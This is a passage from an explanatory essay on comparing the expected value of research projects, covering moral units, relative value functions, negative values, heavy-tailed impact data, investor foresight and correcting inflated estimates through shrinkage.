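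The value of a reference item can also be uncertain. Suppose a reference paper is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 100 units, depending on whether its theory is right.

| Project | Value if the paper is worth 1 | Value if the paper is worth 100 | Average multiple of the paper | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 100 | 5.5 | 55 |
| D | 1 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 500.5 |

The ratio of each project's value to the paper's averages 5.5, but D's expected value is nine times C's. Analysts should therefore choose a reference item whose value they know fairly well, or ask judges directly for the ratio of expected values.

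### When there is no common unit

In some comparisons, people disagree about what makes an outcome valuable. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik gives the example of someone who can spare either one human or two elephants from temporary pain. For simplicity, he uses an outdated estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. The person thinks there is a 50% chance that all individuals count equally and a 50% chance that they count in proportion to how many neurons they have.

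If the value of helping the human is fixed at 1, helping the two elephants is worth 2 on the first view and 0.5 on the second, which averages to 1.25. If the value of helping the two elephants is fixed at 1 instead, the average for helping the human is also 1.25.

Tomasik argues that the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose someone measures happiness by a single standard and has studied humans but not elephants. The human's value is then known, so it should stay fixed, and the elephants come out ahead. But two moral views have separate scales, and no fact determines how to convert between them. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change what a believer in that view should do, but it does change the average across views. When Tomasik does this to the view that favours the human, the human scores 500.5 on average and the elephants 251.

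The choice of unit can determine where a donor's whole budget goes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. If the human's value is fixed, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. If the chicken's value is fixed instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or infinitely many, so the average is infinite and no number of chickens could outweigh one human.

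One way to choose a unit is to fix the value of human welfare. The research organisation Rethink Priorities did this when it compared farmed animals' capacities for welfare, setting humans at 1 and non-existence at 0 under every theory it considered. Supporters argue that people know how bad their own pain feels, whichever theory explains it, and understand other animals' pain by comparison. How much the animals feel remains uncertain, and is a factual question.

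Critics object that an alien could reason the same way. If a human and an alien each think the other is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much, and each sets their own welfare at 1, each will conclude that the other should come first. The critics also imagine someone who has forgotten what pleasure and pain are like, has no reason to favour either side, and so might pay a penny to help the human. After feeling human pain again, this person would set human welfare at 1 and pay to switch to helping the alien, whatever the pain was like. Supporters reply that the human and the alien have different evidence, and that real people already know what their own experiences are like.

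Using human welfare as the fixed unit seems reasonable when people are unsure how much a chicken feels. It helps less when they are unsure how to compare two things that matter to humans, such as a pleasure and a fulfilled ambition, because either could serve as the unit.

Another proposal, the *zero-one rule*, assigns each view's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best outcome a score of 1. This produces a tie in the elephant example. Tomasik objects that the rule would push anyone who takes egoism seriously towards selfishness, since it is easier to get halfway to the best possible life for yourself than for every animal on Earth. The rule also fails for views on which value has no upper or lower limit.

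Similar views can sometimes share a unit. For example, one view might value only pleasure while another values both pleasure and autonomy. If both value pleasure for the same reasons, an analyst can treat a given pleasure as equally valuable on both. This doesn't work when the views have little in common. Tomasik prefers to avoid a common unit and imagines a *moral parliament* in which factions representing the different views bargain over how to divide resources. This avoids an arbitrary average, but someone still has to decide how much power each faction gets, and the bargaining produces a budget rather than a ratio of values.

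Most comparisons between research projects don't raise this difficulty. If a funder has settled on one standard of value, uncertainty about how well each project will meet that standard is factual, and the funder can estimate both expected values in the same unit.

### Relative value functions and shared uncertainty

The same unknown fact often affects the value of two projects. Two software tools for one research method will both be valuable if the method becomes important, and both nearly useless if it doesn't. Separate value ranges for the two tools don't show this connection. Ozzie Gooen and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute developed *relative value functions* partly to preserve it.

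A relative value function is a program that takes the names of any two items and returns a probability distribution for their relative value.

1. The modeller defines each item's value, often as a multiple of another item or of an unknown factor.
2. The program draws thousands of random samples. Within a sample, each unknown factor has one value, which the program uses for every item that depends on it.
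3. The program divides one item's value by the other's within each sample, so any factor that multiplies both cancels out.

A fuller version returns the two values together as a *joint distribution* instead of only their ratio. The institute's example covers two sums of money and two small risks of death. Four main lines of code, plus some standard code, produce all 16 entries in the comparison table.

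To see how much the shared factor matters, suppose the research method's importance has a 90% range of 1 to 1,000. Tool A's value is this importance times a multiplier with a 90% range of 0.5 to 2, and tool B's is the same importance times a multiplier with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6. The importance and the two multipliers are log-normally distributed and independent of one another. Taken separately, tool A's value has a 90% range of 0.9 to 1,070, and tool B's has a 90% range of 2.8 to 3,200.

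If the analyst keeps the factor shared by both tools, it cancels in the ratio, and only the tools' own factors contribute uncertainty. Each of these has a standard deviation of 0.42 in natural logarithms, so the standard deviation of the log ratio is √(0.42² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.60. Someone who sees only the two separate ranges and treats them as independent will get √(2.14² + 2.14²) ≈ 3.03.

| Result | Shared factor kept | Tools treated as independent |
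|---|---|---|
| Median of B/A | 3 | 3 |
| 90% range of B/A | 1.1 to 8.0 | 0.02 to 440 |
| Chance that A is worth more than B | 3% | 36% |
| Average of B/A | 3.6 | 295 |
| Expected value of B ÷ expected value of A | 3 | 3 |
| Most that a perfect review is worth, as a share of B's expected value | 0.4% | 26% |

Correlation does not affect the ratio of expected values, because each expected value depends only on that tool's own distribution. A funder who only wants the tool with the higher expected value can therefore ignore correlation, but one deciding whether to investigate further needs to account for it. If the funder leaves out the shared factor, the choice looks close enough to justify an expensive review, even though a perfect review would be worth almost nothing.

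The table also shows how people can misuse these functions. The program returns a distribution for B/A, and a user who averages it will get 3.6 instead of the correct 3. To get 3, the user has to average each tool's value across the samples and then divide.

A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the tables in the institute's demonstration were fully consistent, so anyone could rebuild a whole table from one row. If a paper is worth 20 reference items and a tool is worth 60, the tool must be worth 3 papers. A list of values in a single unit would therefore seem to serve the same purpose. Gooen replied that this works only if the list keeps the correlations between the values, which such lists almost never do in practice, and the commenter agreed. A list in one unit would be just as good if it stored the joint samples, so the ratio format is mainly a convenient way to write and display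 them.

Perfect consistency also makes a modeller's mistakes harder to see. When Yagudin's comparisons gave 400 by one route and 33 by another, the conflict showed how unreliable his answers were. A program that derives every ratio from one set of definitions cannot produce such a conflict. In the example, the narrow range of 1.1 to 8.0 depends on the assumption that the method's importance affects both tools equally. If tool B would also be useful for other methods, the true range is wider.

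### Zero and negative values

The ratios so far have all been between positive values. A ratio is undefined when the denominator is zero, and the ratio of two harms is positive, just like the ratio of two benefits. Two people might therefore both give a ratio of 3 when comparing two projects to develop meat substitutes, although one thinks both projects do good and the other thinks both do harm. A joint distribution would show this difference because it keeps the sign of each value.

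In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere reports that in the 2022 trial he combined estimates with geometric means without considering that some might be negative. This "wrought havoc", particularly when a grant had both positive and negative estimates. For example, the geometric mean of −4 and 9 is the square root of −36, which is not a real number. For −4 and −9, the formula gives 6, so two estimates of harm combine into an estimate of benefit.

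The judges may also have disagreed about what zero meant. Sempere intended a grant with no further effects on the world to score 0, but he did not say so explicitly. A judge who subtracted the good the money could have done elsewhere would have given a merely mediocre grant a negative score.

The ratio of two expected values becomes unstable even when only one of them is close to zero. Suppose project A has an equal chance of doing 10 units of good or 9 units of harm, and project B's expected value is 5. A's expected value is 0.5, so B is worth 10 times as much. If the possible harm is 11 units instead of 9, A's expected value is −0.5 and the ratio is −10. The difference between the two expected values rises only from 4.5 to 5.5.

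Health economists now often use differences for this reason. Suppose one treatment saves $1,000 and adds 0.1 years of healthy life, and another costs an extra $1,000 and takes away 0.1 years. Both have a cost-effectiveness ratio of −$10,000 per year, although the first is better in every way and the second is worse in every way. *The Negative Side of Cost-effectiveness Analysis-Reply* agrees with an earlier letter by Stinnett and Mullahy that ratios cause trouble when the range of uncertainty includes such cases. Stinnett and Mullahy's *Net Health Benefits* proposes a difference instead. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* gives the version in money:

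net benefit = λΔE − ΔC

Here ΔE is the extra effect, ΔC is the extra cost, and λ is the amount a decision maker will pay for one unit of effect. If λ is $50,000 per year of healthy life, the first treatment has a net benefit of $6,000 and the second −$6,000. Differences also make many options easier to compare at once, which is one reason *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Contemporary Advanced Prostate Cancer Treatment Sequences* gives its results in this form.

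However, differences need a common unit and a value for λ. A funder can use a reference item that is clearly worth something as the unit, and set λ by estimating what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Differences are also less informative on their own, since two projects that differ by 50 units could be worth 51 and 1, or 1,050 and 1,000.

The analyst can instead ask separately how likely the project is to help, do nothing or do harm, and how large each effect would be. The judge can then use a logarithmic scale for the sizes. But averaging the signs and the sizes separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 200 units of harm. The most likely sign is positive and the geometric mean of the sizes is about 13, so the project looks worthwhile, but its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.

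The safe way to combine the answers is in a mixture. The earlier project with a 20% chance of being worth 10 to 1,000 units had an expected value of 53. Adding a 10% chance of equally large harm reduces this to 27. Mixtures take more effort, and judges may have little idea how likely harm is. But the funder can at least use their answers to see how much the decision depends on that probability. The funder can then subtract one project's expected value from another's, and report a ratio only if both values are comfortably above zero.

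## How unequal the impact of research is

Finished research projects can differ in value by a factor of thousands even if nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Someone who says that the best projects are worth 1,000 times as much as typical ones could be describing any of three spreads:

- the spread of outcomes, which is how much projects differ in what they turned out to achieve
- the spread of expected values, which is how much projects differ in what a well-informed judge would expect of them before they start
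- the uncertainty about one project, which is how wide a judge's distribution for that project is

A funder can gain by choosing well only if expected values differ, but most of the data describe outcomes.

### A lottery and a formula

80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) gives the example of a lottery in which 1,000 people each buy a ticket and one ticket wins. Suppose the prize is $1,000. Every ticket has an expected value of $1 before the draw, but afterwards one is worth $1,000 and the rest are worth nothing. A study of past lotteries would correctly find that the top 0.1% of tickets produced all the value, but this wouldn't help anyone choose a ticket.

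Research is more predictable than a lottery, and how much more depends on how well judges can forecast. Suppose that outcomes are log-normal, that σ is the standard deviation of their natural logarithms, and that judges' forecasts have a correlation of r with those logarithms. If everything follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and the judges are well calibrated:

1. The logarithms of the expected values have a standard deviation of rσ.
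2. The judge's distribution for the logarithm of one project's value has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r²).
3. If the middle 90% of outcomes span a factor of R, the middle 90% of expected values span a factor of R^r.

The table applies this to outcomes that span a factor of 10,000.

| Correlation of forecasts with outcomes | Span of expected values | Span of the judge's range for one project |
|---|---|---|
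| 0 (a lottery) | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 9,500 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2,900 |
| 0.9 | 4,000 | 55 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, expected values are far closer together than outcomes. The size of the correlation therefore matters as much to a funder as the inequality of outcomes.

### Citations, patents and new companies

Most papers get few citations, while a small number get very many. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) counted citations to 1,046 papers from a Brazilian conference on AI. The median was 2 and the mean 6.5. The top 1% of papers had 27% of the citations, or about 180 each. In *StatCite* (2026), which covers statistics journals, the top 20% of articles received about 80% of the citations from other articles in the dataset. If citations are log-normal, that 80/20 split means an article at the 95th percentile has about 250 times as many citations as one at the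 5th.

*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) also found a distribution resembling a log-normal. Seven papers had more than 1,000 citations after five years, and one had 5,229. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) found more inequality among preprints than among journal articles, even after excluding the top and bottom 1% of papers.

Patents can be compared by their monetary value. In estimates that Pakes published in 1986, reported in *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*, the top 10% of patents accounted for 69% of the total value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany, and the bottom half for between 2% and 7%. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of innovations accounted for between 48% and 93% of the returns, depending on the sample.

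Returns on investments in new companies are similarly unequal. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American companies that first received early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these companies produced about half of the gross return. Google was one of the largest successes. Two firms each invested $12.5 million in it in 1999, and by 2005 one of the stakes was worth more than $4 billion.

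### Health programmes

Data on health programmes are closer to what a funder needs, because each figure is an estimate of what a type of programme usually achieves per dollar. The philosopher Toby Ord, who made the differences between programmes widely known, noted in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013) that the least effective measure against HIV and AIDS produced less than 0.1% of the value of the most effective. Across all of the about 100 health measures he used, the best was around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst.

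80,000 Hours collected similar datasets from other fields. The table compares the average of the top 2.5% of programmes with the median and the mean.

| Programmes | Top 2.5% ÷ median | Top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries (Ord's data) | 52 | 11 |
| Public health in Britain | 120 | 15 |
| US social policies that did good | 68 | 16 |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 | 20 |
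| Reducing greenhouse gases | 18 | 8 |
| Education in Britain | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The comparison with the mean better measures the possible gain from choosing well, because someone who picks a programme at random gets the mean on average. In Ord's data, the mean is more than four times the median. The table leaves out the 19% of US social policies that did more harm than good.

These ratios overstate the true differences because some programmes reached the top 2.5% through studies that overestimated their effects by chance, so their estimates would tend to regress to the mean. GiveWell's 2022 figure for malaria nets, for example, was about 15 times lower than the one in Ord's data, partly because other funders had already taken the best opportunities. After allowing for such problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable programmes are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, compared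 with 8 to 20 times in most of the data.

The datasets also leave out most research and political advocacy, because trials can't easily measure them, though they may include some of the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours guesses that including them would widen the spread by another factor of 2 to 10, but has no data on this. The health figures are therefore good evidence that true differences are smaller than measured ones, but much weaker evidence about how much the impact of research varies.

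### Log-normal and power-law tails

Researchers disagree about whether the most extreme results follow a log-normal distribution or a *power law*. Under a power law with exponent α, the probability density above some threshold x_min is proportional to x^(−α), and the chance that a value from this tail exceeds x is

(x/x_min)^(−(α − 1))

Each tenfold increase in x therefore divides the chance by the same number, whereas under a log-normal distribution that number grows with each increase.

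Suppose a log-normal distribution has a median of 10 and a 5% chance of exceeding 100. A power law with α = 3 matches the log-normal's chance of exceeding 100 and its chance of exceeding 1,000.

| Value | Chance of exceeding it, log-normal | Chance of exceeding it, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 316 | 1 in 147 | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 200,000 |
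| 100,000 | 1 in 42 billion | 1 in 20 million |

In a sample of 2,000 projects, we should expect about 14 projects with values above 316 if the log-normal is right and 10 if the power law is right, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two distributions differ greatly above 10,000, but the sample will almost certainly contain no project that valuable.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (*Power-law distributions in empirical data*, 2007) tested 24 datasets that people had thought might follow power laws. A power law was plausible for 17, but they could rule out a log-normal for only one, the sizes of files sent over the web. Their citation data covered 415,229 papers from 1981, but only 3,455 had enough citations to belong to the possible power-law tail, and both distributions fitted those papers. They also warn that a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, the traditional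 sign of a power law, isn't enough to establish one.

Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, tested whether citations to 2.2 million articles in 27 fields follow a power law. He rejected the power law in 13 fields, including computer science and mathematics, and the log-normal fitted better in 10 of those. In the other fields, he usually couldn't distinguish the power law from most of the alternative distributions. Where a power law was plausible, it usually described less than 1% of papers. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* reports that a later edition of Ord's health data fits both a power law and a log-normal well.

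### When the average stops being useful

The shape of the tail matters to a funder mainly if the exponent is small. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the mean of a power law as

mean = x_min × (α − 1)/(α − 2)

The mean of a power law is 2 times the threshold when α is 3, 11 times when α is 2.1, and infinite when α is 2 or less. In the example with α = 3, values above 100 add about 10 to the mean under the power law and 11 under the log-normal, so the choice of distribution hardly affects the expected value. Brzezinski's exponents for citations ran from about 3.2 to 4.7, so the choice of distribution for their tail also has little effect on the average.

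Financial returns may be more unequal than citations. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated the tail index, which equals α − 1, for several sets of patents. It was between 3 and 5 for citations but only about 0.7 for returns, which puts α at about 1.7. If that is right, the distribution of returns has no finite mean. The returns data included owners' own estimates and a small set of Harvard's licence revenues, so the estimate for returns is less reliable than those for citations.

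Any real sample has a finite average, but with an index of 0.7 that average tends to keep rising as the sample grows. Multiplying the number of projects by 10 typically makes the largest result about 27 times as large and the average nearly 3 times as large. A funder who averaged the value of 100 past grants would probably find a much higher average after 1,000.

The value of research presumably has an upper limit, which would make the mean finite. But the mean would depend on that limit, which nobody has observed. With an index of 0.7 and a threshold of 1, a limit of one million gives a mean of about 145, and a limit of one billion gives about 1,170.

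Even a log-normal distribution can make averages unreliable. If the middle 90% of outcomes run from 1 to 10,000, the average of 100 independent grants has a standard deviation five times its mean. Reducing that to a tenth of the mean would take about 250,000 grants. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that even a large portfolio of projects leaves substantial variation, and that people shouldn't judge a research programme harshly for having many failed projects. However, a bad programme can then look the same as a good but unlucky one for years.

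### What citations fail to measure

Citations give some indication of value. In *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999) obtained value estimates for 964 inventions. Patents that owners had paid to keep to full term were cited more than patents that owners had let lapse.

Citations probably understate how much the best work differs from the rest. If citations and returns ranked inventions in the same order, Silverberg and Verspagen's tail indices would imply that, near the top of the scale, an invention with twice the citations has 20 to 140 times the returns. The two rankings don't match exactly, and the figures come from different sets of patents, but a paper with twice as many citations could easily be far more than twice as valuable.

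Luck also affects citations, since researchers tend to find and cite papers that others have cited. *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) shows that chance alone can produce a heavy tail, and concludes that citation counts can't indicate scientific quality. That conclusion is too strong, because a pattern that chance could produce may still have other causes. Harhoff and colleagues' results also suggest that citations reflect more than luck. Still, unequal citations are not in themselves evidence that the papers differed much in quality.

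Citations don't measure counterfactual value. A paper may get thousands of citations for a result that another team would have published a month later. A citation that criticises a paper counts the same as one that builds on it. A result that persuades people to abandon a bad idea may get few citations because few people keep working on that idea. Software, private advice and influence on policy often produce no citations.

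### Tomasik's argument against very large ratios

Tomasik argues that charities' expected values differ by much less than the headline ratios. He thinks many charities differ by a factor of 10 to 100, and those in the same field generally by a factor of less than 10. These figures compare the value of an extra dollar, as judged by someone who has studied a charity for years, and they exclude obviously useless charities. They also ignore whether the effect is good or bad, so a charity with a tenth of another's effect might be doing harm.

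His first argument is that side effects narrow the gap between charities. Suppose charity A scores 1,000 on its main purpose and charity B scores 1. On three other effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 147. One of his examples is a paper on dung beetles, where the work also trains young scientists and develops methods that other fields can use.

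The strength of this argument depends on how large the side effects are. If two projects' main results are worth 3,000 and 1, and each also trains a researcher worth 5, the ratio falls only from 3,000 to about 500. For it to fall below 100, the training would have to be worth about 30 times the weaker project's main result.

Side effects may multiply the main effect instead of adding to it. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) says that if total impact is direct impact times indirect impact, a 1,000-fold difference in direct impact remains a 1,000-fold difference in expected total impact. This holds only if the two factors are uncorrelated and the indirect factor has the same average for both charities. Research has both kinds of side effect. Training a scientist is valuable even if the project fails, while later work that builds on a result is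 worth more when the result is important. A contributor to *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness* says that each extra multiplier also raises the chance that the project won't work at all.

Tomasik next argues that other donors tend to fund outstanding projects anyway, so an extra dollar may do little for a brilliant researcher who already has plenty of money. In 2014, he guessed that work on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year and predicted that it would become a mainstream field with far more money. It did, but the early work may have helped bring in the later money, and Tomasik accepts that this could be the early work's most important effect. He also accepts that charities compete much less efficiently than companies, especially when donors disagree about what is valuable.

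People also move between causes. If 5% of those who join cause W later switch to cause X, then recruiting someone to W is worth about 5% as much as recruiting them to X, which limits the ratio to about 20. If only 1 in 1,000 people switch, the limit rises to 1,000. This is a good argument about outreach, but a technical paper may recruit hardly anyone. Projects can also draw people away from better causes.

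Another reason for doubt is that an apparently brilliant idea is probably either wrong or easy enough that someone else will soon have it. A funder therefore has good reason to lower an extreme estimate, but this reason doesn't apply equally to every researcher. Tomasik accepts that Einstein, after several great discoveries, could reasonably have thought himself worth hundreds of ordinary scientists.

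Tomasik's last argument is that people who reason alike tend to make the same choices, so one person's decision to help others now may be matched by similar decisions by vast numbers of people in the future. This could make a small project far more important than it looks. However, he calls his own numerical example unrealistic and says the effect could also be negative, so the argument mostly adds uncertainty.

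Tomasik accepts that a funder should act on current expected values, even if they differ enormously. If one charity has an expected value of 0 and another of 1,000, a donor who has to choose today should support the second. But Tomasik expects further study to reduce most large ratios, because an estimate close to zero will probably move away from zero, though it may move in either direction.

Tomasik's argument works better for broad comparisons between charities than for comparisons between individual research projects, where one result may account for most of the value. He later wrote that the argument is more plausible if many parts of society shape the future, and less plausible if a small group, identifiable in advance, will have far more influence than everyone else.

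### How much investors could foresee

Venture capital investors sometimes score companies before investing, so their forecasts can be tested directly against later returns. Kerr and colleagues obtained such scores from a successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion. The correlation between scores and returns was only 0.1. Companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed or did moderately well. Among a group of individual investors, the correlation between initial interest in a company and its later success was below 0.1.

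If outcomes span a factor of 10,000 and forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with the logarithms of those outcomes, expected values span a factor of only 2.5. But the firm's scores covered only companies it had chosen to fund, so the correlation understates its skill. If the firm had backed the top tenth of applicants by score, a correlation of 0.1 among those companies would imply one of about 0.24 among all applicants, and expected values would span a factor of about 9. The firm may have been good at rejecting weak applicants but unable to tell which of the strong ones would succeed.

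Othman (2020) calculates in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* that investing in every early-stage company would beat about three quarters of venture funds. This is weak evidence that the funds choose badly, because most funds that chose at random would also miss the rare winners and earn below-average returns.

Investors can learn more by starting small. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected profit is −$10, so it isn't worth funding outright. Now suppose an early test has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. A project that passes has an expected profit of $890, and the investor can drop one that fails, so the test is worth up to $89. Such projects all look identical before the test but have very different expected values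 afterwards, even though nobody has become better at judging proposals.

Research funders may do better or worse than these investors. A reviewer can often tell whether a method is sound, while an investor also has to predict customers and competitors. But investors eventually find out how much money each company made, so they have a better chance than grantmakers of learning from their mistakes.

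A funder could measure its foresight by recording reviewers' scores and later asking people who haven't seen those scores to value the results. Funding a few lower-scoring applicants at random would show how skilled reviewers are at rejecting weak proposals. The funder could also test language models this way, using projects that finished after the models' training data ended. With 100 finished projects, the margin of error on the correlation between scores and later valuations would be about ±0.2. That is enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.5, and so to tell whether expected values span a factor of about 2.5 or 100.

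## Correcting high estimates before acting on them

A funder who collects estimates for 100 projects and pays for the one with the highest will usually be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimates tend to regress toward the mean. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. It arises only because the funder looks at the estimates before choosing. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2020) shows that someone who picks a project before seeing the estimates has no reason to expect it to fall short of an unbiased estimate.

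### How large the overestimate is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives corrected figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. Because of a simulation mistake, the original paper's figures were far too low for most of the gaps between values (0.22 for a gap of 1).

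| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

When estimates span orders of magnitude, the same arithmetic applies to their logarithms. Suppose a funder's projects are all equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The highest of 3 estimates will typically be 7 times too high, the highest of 10 will be 35 times too high, and the highest of 100 about 320 times. Looking at more projects makes the highest estimate less believable, although it also gives the funder more chances to find a good project.

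### Shrinking an estimate toward the typical project

The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate toward the value of a typical project. Let t be the base-10 logarithm of a project's true value and x the base-10 logarithm of its estimated value, with both values expressed as multiples of the median project's value.

1. Before anyone assesses the project, t follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. This is the *prior*.
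2. The estimate is x = t + error, where the error follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s and does not depend on t.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of t after seeing x is proportional to exp(−t²/2τ²) × exp(−(x − t)²/2s²).
4. Collecting the terms in t gives another bell curve, with mean x × τ²/(τ² + s²) and variance τ²s²/(τ² + s²).

Suppose τ = 0.5 and s = 1, and a project's raw estimate is 1,000 times the typical project, so x = 3. The multiplier is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the corrected logarithm is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the median is 10^0.6, or about 4 times the typical project. If τ is 1.5 instead, the multiplier is 2.25/3.25 = 0.69 and the median is about 120 times the typical project.

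| Error in the estimate (s) | Median if τ = 0.5 | Median if τ = 1 | Median if τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 250 | 500 |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 120 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 12 |

All nine figures start from the same raw estimate of 1,000. The assumed spread matters as much as the quality of the assessment, and the available data on the spread of research impact are not enough to determine which column is right.

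With s = 1, the project with a raw estimate of 1,000 has an expected value 6.8 times that of the typical project if τ is 0.5 and about 750 times if τ is 1.5. But the average project is also worth more than the typical one, by a factor of 1.9 if τ is 0.5 and 390 if τ is 1.5. A wider spread raises the expected value of a randomly chosen project because it could be one of the rare enormous successes. The project with the high estimate therefore has an expected value 3.5 times that of a randomly chosen project if τ is 0.5, but only 1.9 times if τ is 1.5. Compared with a project that the same method had rated as typical, the ratios are 4 and 120.

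Choosing by estimates is still worthwhile. With 100 projects, τ = 0.5 and s = 1, the highest estimate will typically be about 640 times the median project's value, and the project with that estimate will typically be worth 3.6 times the median. The best project is worth about 18 times the median, but the funder can't tell which one it is.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

If every estimate has the same s, shrinkage changes the projects' estimated values but not their ranking. When the errors differ, the ranking can change completely. *How much do you believe your results* describes 2,000 hypothetical trials of health programmes whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half. The right multiplier is 0.5 for the precise trials and 0.1 for the noisy ones. Almost all of the ten programmes with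 the best raw results will come from the noisy trials, but the ten best after shrinkage will almost certainly come from the precise ones.

The best-looking programme is likely to come from a precise trial even if the programmes in the noisy trials are one standard deviation better on average. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* makes a similar point with a model of a charity evaluator, in which more uncertain options rank above better ones.

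A funder can estimate the multiplier by having two people assess the same projects separately. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their logarithmic estimates equals τ²/(τ² + s²), so a correlation of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 0.2. Errors that both assessors share will raise the correlation and make the correction too small. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates the spread of true values from the whole set of options. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar paper by the statistician both used this method.

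Shrinking an estimate twice is also a mistake. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* warns that people may already have allowed for most projects being ordinary when they give estimates. If a judge privately arrived at 1,000 and reported 4, a funder who applies the multiplier of 0.2 to the logarithm again will get 1.3. The funder should ask whether the number reflects only the evidence for this project or the judge's opinion after considering everything.

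### When extreme values are more common

Bell curves on the logarithmic scale may understate how often extreme projects or extreme errors occur. The table keeps τ = 0.5 and s = 1 but replaces one of the two bell curves with a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails, and its upper tail is a power law on the ordinary scale.

| Raw estimate | Median, both bell curves | Median, heavier tail for projects | Median, heavier tail for errors |
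|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 19 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 150 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 1,500 | 2.3 |

If the project values have the heavier tail, the correction divides all very high estimates by roughly 670, so a tenfold higher estimate still means a tenfold higher median. If the errors have the heavier tail, no estimate can raise the median above 2.3. A larger error then explains each further tenfold increase about equally well whether the project is good or ordinary, so the increase adds no information about the project. At a raw estimate of 1,000, the first two models almost agree, so a funder whose estimates never go higher would have trouble telling them apart.

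The effect is even stronger when we don't know how noisy an estimate is. In another example from *How much do you believe your results*, most trials have errors with a standard deviation between 1 and 3, but a few have much larger ones, and the reader can't tell which. The best guess about a programme's quality rises to 0.57 standard deviations above average when the trial result is 2.8, then falls for higher results, because a very high result is mainly evidence that the trial was noisy. A reader replying to *How much do you believe your results* objects that such examples depend on true differences being about as large as the noise. If the best programme is 10 standard deviations above the mean, ordinary noise hardly affects its estimate. This objection is a good one for large trials that measure an outcome directly, but it is weaker for research, where an estimate is often a product of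 guesses and its error grows in proportion to its size.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general results about selection. They mainly study AI models trained to maximise an imperfect measure of quality, but one of their setups is close to a funder's problem. Each option's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, and someone accepts only options that score above a threshold. How the average true value of the accepted options changes as the threshold rises depends on the tails of the distributions of value and error.

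- If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of the true values is sufficiently thinner, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. Extreme selection then does no better than choosing at random.
- If the tail of the errors shrinks faster than any exponential curve, as a bell curve's does, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit.

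Both results can also apply to the logarithms of ratio estimates. The Laplace errors in the table lie on the border between the two cases, so the median levels off at 2.3 instead of falling back to 1.

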